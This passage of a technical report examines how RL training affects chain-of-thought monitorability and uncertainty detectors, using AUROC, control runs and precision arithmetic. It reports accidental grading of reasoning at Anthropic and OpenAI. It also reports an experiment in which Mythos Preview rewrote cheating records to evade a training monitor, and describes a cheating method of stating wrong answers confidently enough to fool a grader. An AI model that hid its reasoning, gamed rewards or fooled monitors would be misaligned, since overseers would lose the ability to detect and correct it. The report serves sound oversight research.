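| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a leak that affects 0.2% of samples, a developer would need to check about 1,500. Redwood also suggests a method that scales better, in which a program changes only the chain of thought in finished episodes and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual noise, the grader is using the chain of thought.

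According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed by August that the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic had no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

### What OpenAI's investigation could not rule out

OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake, which Redwood's post had praised it for apparently avoiding. Using a system it had built to scan past training runs, OpenAI found that some graders had received the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect, and Redwood staff reviewed the evidence before publication.

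Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main arguments. The first is that seeing the reasoning hardly changed the graders' scores. Graders with and without access to it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The second is that the monitorability score from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant during the affected training. This score measures how well a monitor can identify properties of a model's behavior. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

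The reviewer mostly agreed, and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is that both measurements are averages. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the monitorability score stayed flat. Since 1.5% of all responses were affected, those mentioning the goal would be 1.5 in 100,000 of the total (not 1.5 in 10,000, as Redwood writes), which still isn't negligible. If the run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, they would account for about 150 million.

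OpenAI had also run smaller experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. The properties it studied did not change much, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but noted that a rare admission of a bad goal might disappear faster than a general tone of confidence. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

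Redwood also warned against focusing only on these leaks. Models often learn from earlier models' outputs, which can pass on hard-to-monitor reasoning. Rewarding a model's final outputs can also change how it reasons.

More recent measurements support that warning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over it. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, even if nobody grades the reasoning.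 The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that outside researchers raised a similar worry in September about OpenAI's Astra, which they said reasons less in visible text.

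Training might also restore some of the monitorability that earlier training removed. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, without using labels or a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models in which earlier training had reduced it, including one that had been trained against a monitor. However, the chain of thought is then no longer left out of training, so a developer would need other evidence that it stays honest. A model could in principle earn this reward by stating its conclusion in the reasoning without explaining how it got there.

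### A before-and-after test

The two companies' experience suggests how to test any signal, including uncertainty signals. Before training, the developer sets aside questions that training will never use, records the original model's answers, and labels each one right or wrong. After training, the developer gives the new model the same questions and labels its answers afresh, because the old labels describe the old answers. The prompt, temperature, number of samples and method of grouping answers should stay the same. The labels should come from a different grader than the reward did, or wrong answers that fool the reward's grader will be counted as right.

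To find out what caused a change in the signal, the developer needs a control run as well as a before-and-after comparison. The control uses the same data and number of steps but leaves the signal out of the reward. Suppose AUROC is 0.85 before training, 0.78 after the control run and 0.70 after the run that used the signal. Ordinary training then explains about 0.07 of the drop, and using the signal explains the other 0.08. The same subtraction applies to gains. CSR raised Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA by 0.208, but half of that gain also appeared with correctness-only training. Signals can also perform worse after the control run than after the run that used them for training. In the toxicity study, held-out probes performed worst after the run that used no probe.

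The runs may also end with different accuracy and so make different errors. It helps to compare them again at checkpoints with about equal accuracy.

On each trained model, the developer should measure three versions of the signal:

| Version | Probe | Agreement or semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Old weights and old cutoff | Same procedure and old cutoff |
| Held-out | A probe fitted on separate data and never used in training | A measure that uses other evidence, such as reworded questions |
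| Refitted | New weights, fitted to the trained model's answers | New cutoff and new conversion to a probability |

The original version shows whether the monitor already in use still works. If it has deteriorated more than the held-out version, training may have exploited weaknesses specific to the version used in training. The refitted version shows whether better weights or a new cutoff would fix the problem. The labels used for refitting must come from answers outside the test set.

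The test needs many wrong answers, which become scarce as a model improves. With 1,000 questions, a 10% error rate and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.027, so a drop of 0.05 between two models could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty somewhat, and repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the AUROC varies from run to run.

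Even a large test can miss a rare failure, as in Redwood's example. If a signal goes from ranking 1% of errors above every right answer to ranking those errors below all of them, AUROC falls by only 0.01. A developer who worries about a particular kind of error, such as wrong drug doses, should test the signal on those errors separately.

A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Anthropic treats its monitors and audits as a "test set" that it doesn't train on or adjust its fixes against. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it, try out fixes on that, and train on data from a third source. An Anthropic experiment shows why this separation matters. Mythos Preview rewrote records of cheating so that a training monitor would be less likely to flag them. No cases fell below the threshold for a severe problem when the model had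 one attempt, but about 40% did when it could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning.

OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability evaluations, which makes it easier to run the same test on several models. It also added results to the published documentation for older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of the evaluations use private data, so outsiders can't repeat the full set.

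### More false alarms from an unchanged detector

Developers often judge a detector by its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision can fall sharply even when the detector hasn't changed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. If training cuts the model's error rate from 30% to 10% and those two rates stay the same, the detector's precision falls from about 79% to 50%.

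| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 270 | 90 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Alarms that are correct | 270 of 340 (79%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 30 of 660 (4.5%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |

Half of the detector's alarms are now false because the trained model makes fewer errors and gives more right answers that can be flagged by mistake. A reviewer who checks the alarms may wrongly conclude that training broke the detector. Treated as a yes/no signal, the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 both before and after training, and an answer it doesn't flag is more likely to be right than before.

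Because the detector flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 9. This raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7 (79% precision) before training, but only from 1:9 to 1:1 (50% precision) afterwards. To keep its precision at 79% after training, the detector would have to flag only 2.6% of right answers while still catching 90% of errors.

The same shift affects calibration. If a product shows users a 79% chance that a flagged answer is wrong, that figure is now far too high, even though the detector ranks answers as well as before. The developer can correct the figure without refitting the detector by multiplying its odds by 7/27, the ratio of the new overall odds of an error to the old.

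Real training rarely removes errors at random, so the detector may no longer catch 90% of errors either. If all 200 errors that disappeared were ones it used to catch, it now catches 70 of the remaining 100, and its precision is 70/160, or 44%. It may still treat every remaining error exactly as it did before. The developer can check this on the questions that the model gets wrong in the same way before and after training. If the detector caught 70 of those 100 errors before training and still does, the drop comes from a change in which errors remain, not from damage to the detector.

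### Measuring overlap between signals

A held-out signal is a poor check on the trained signal if the two overlap. Measuring that overlap requires labelled errors.

First, the developer sets the cutoffs so that both signals flag the same share of right answers, say 10%. Otherwise one signal could appear to catch more errors just by raising more alarms. Next comes a count of the errors that each signal misses and the errors that both miss. Suppose that, out of 200 errors, the trained signal misses 40, the held-out signal misses 40, and both miss 24. If the misses were independent, both would miss only 8. The correlation between misses is

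(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5.

The held-out signal catches 80% of all errors but only 40% (16 of 40) of those the trained signal misses. The 40% figure is the relevant one if training mostly removes errors that the trained signal catches.

Cutoffs discard some information, so it also helps to fit one small predictor to the trained signal alone and another to both signals, then compare their AUROC on new labelled answers. The held-out signal offers little extra protection if adding it doesn't raise AUROC, even if it looks good by itself.

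Training on one signal can damage another, even if the two had little overlap beforehand. The developer should therefore repeat the measurement after training and compare the held-out signal's AUROC with its value in the control run.

A monitor can also miss the same behavior as the grader that supplies the reward. In one test, Anthropic's training monitor detected about 90% of the cheating methods. One method it didn't detect reliably was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Training would reward that behavior, and the monitor would often miss it.

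The errors that the trained signal misses are the scarcest part of the data. With only 40 of them, the 40% catch rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A developer can find more by labelling extra answers that the trained signal rates as certain, since the missed errors are among those answers.
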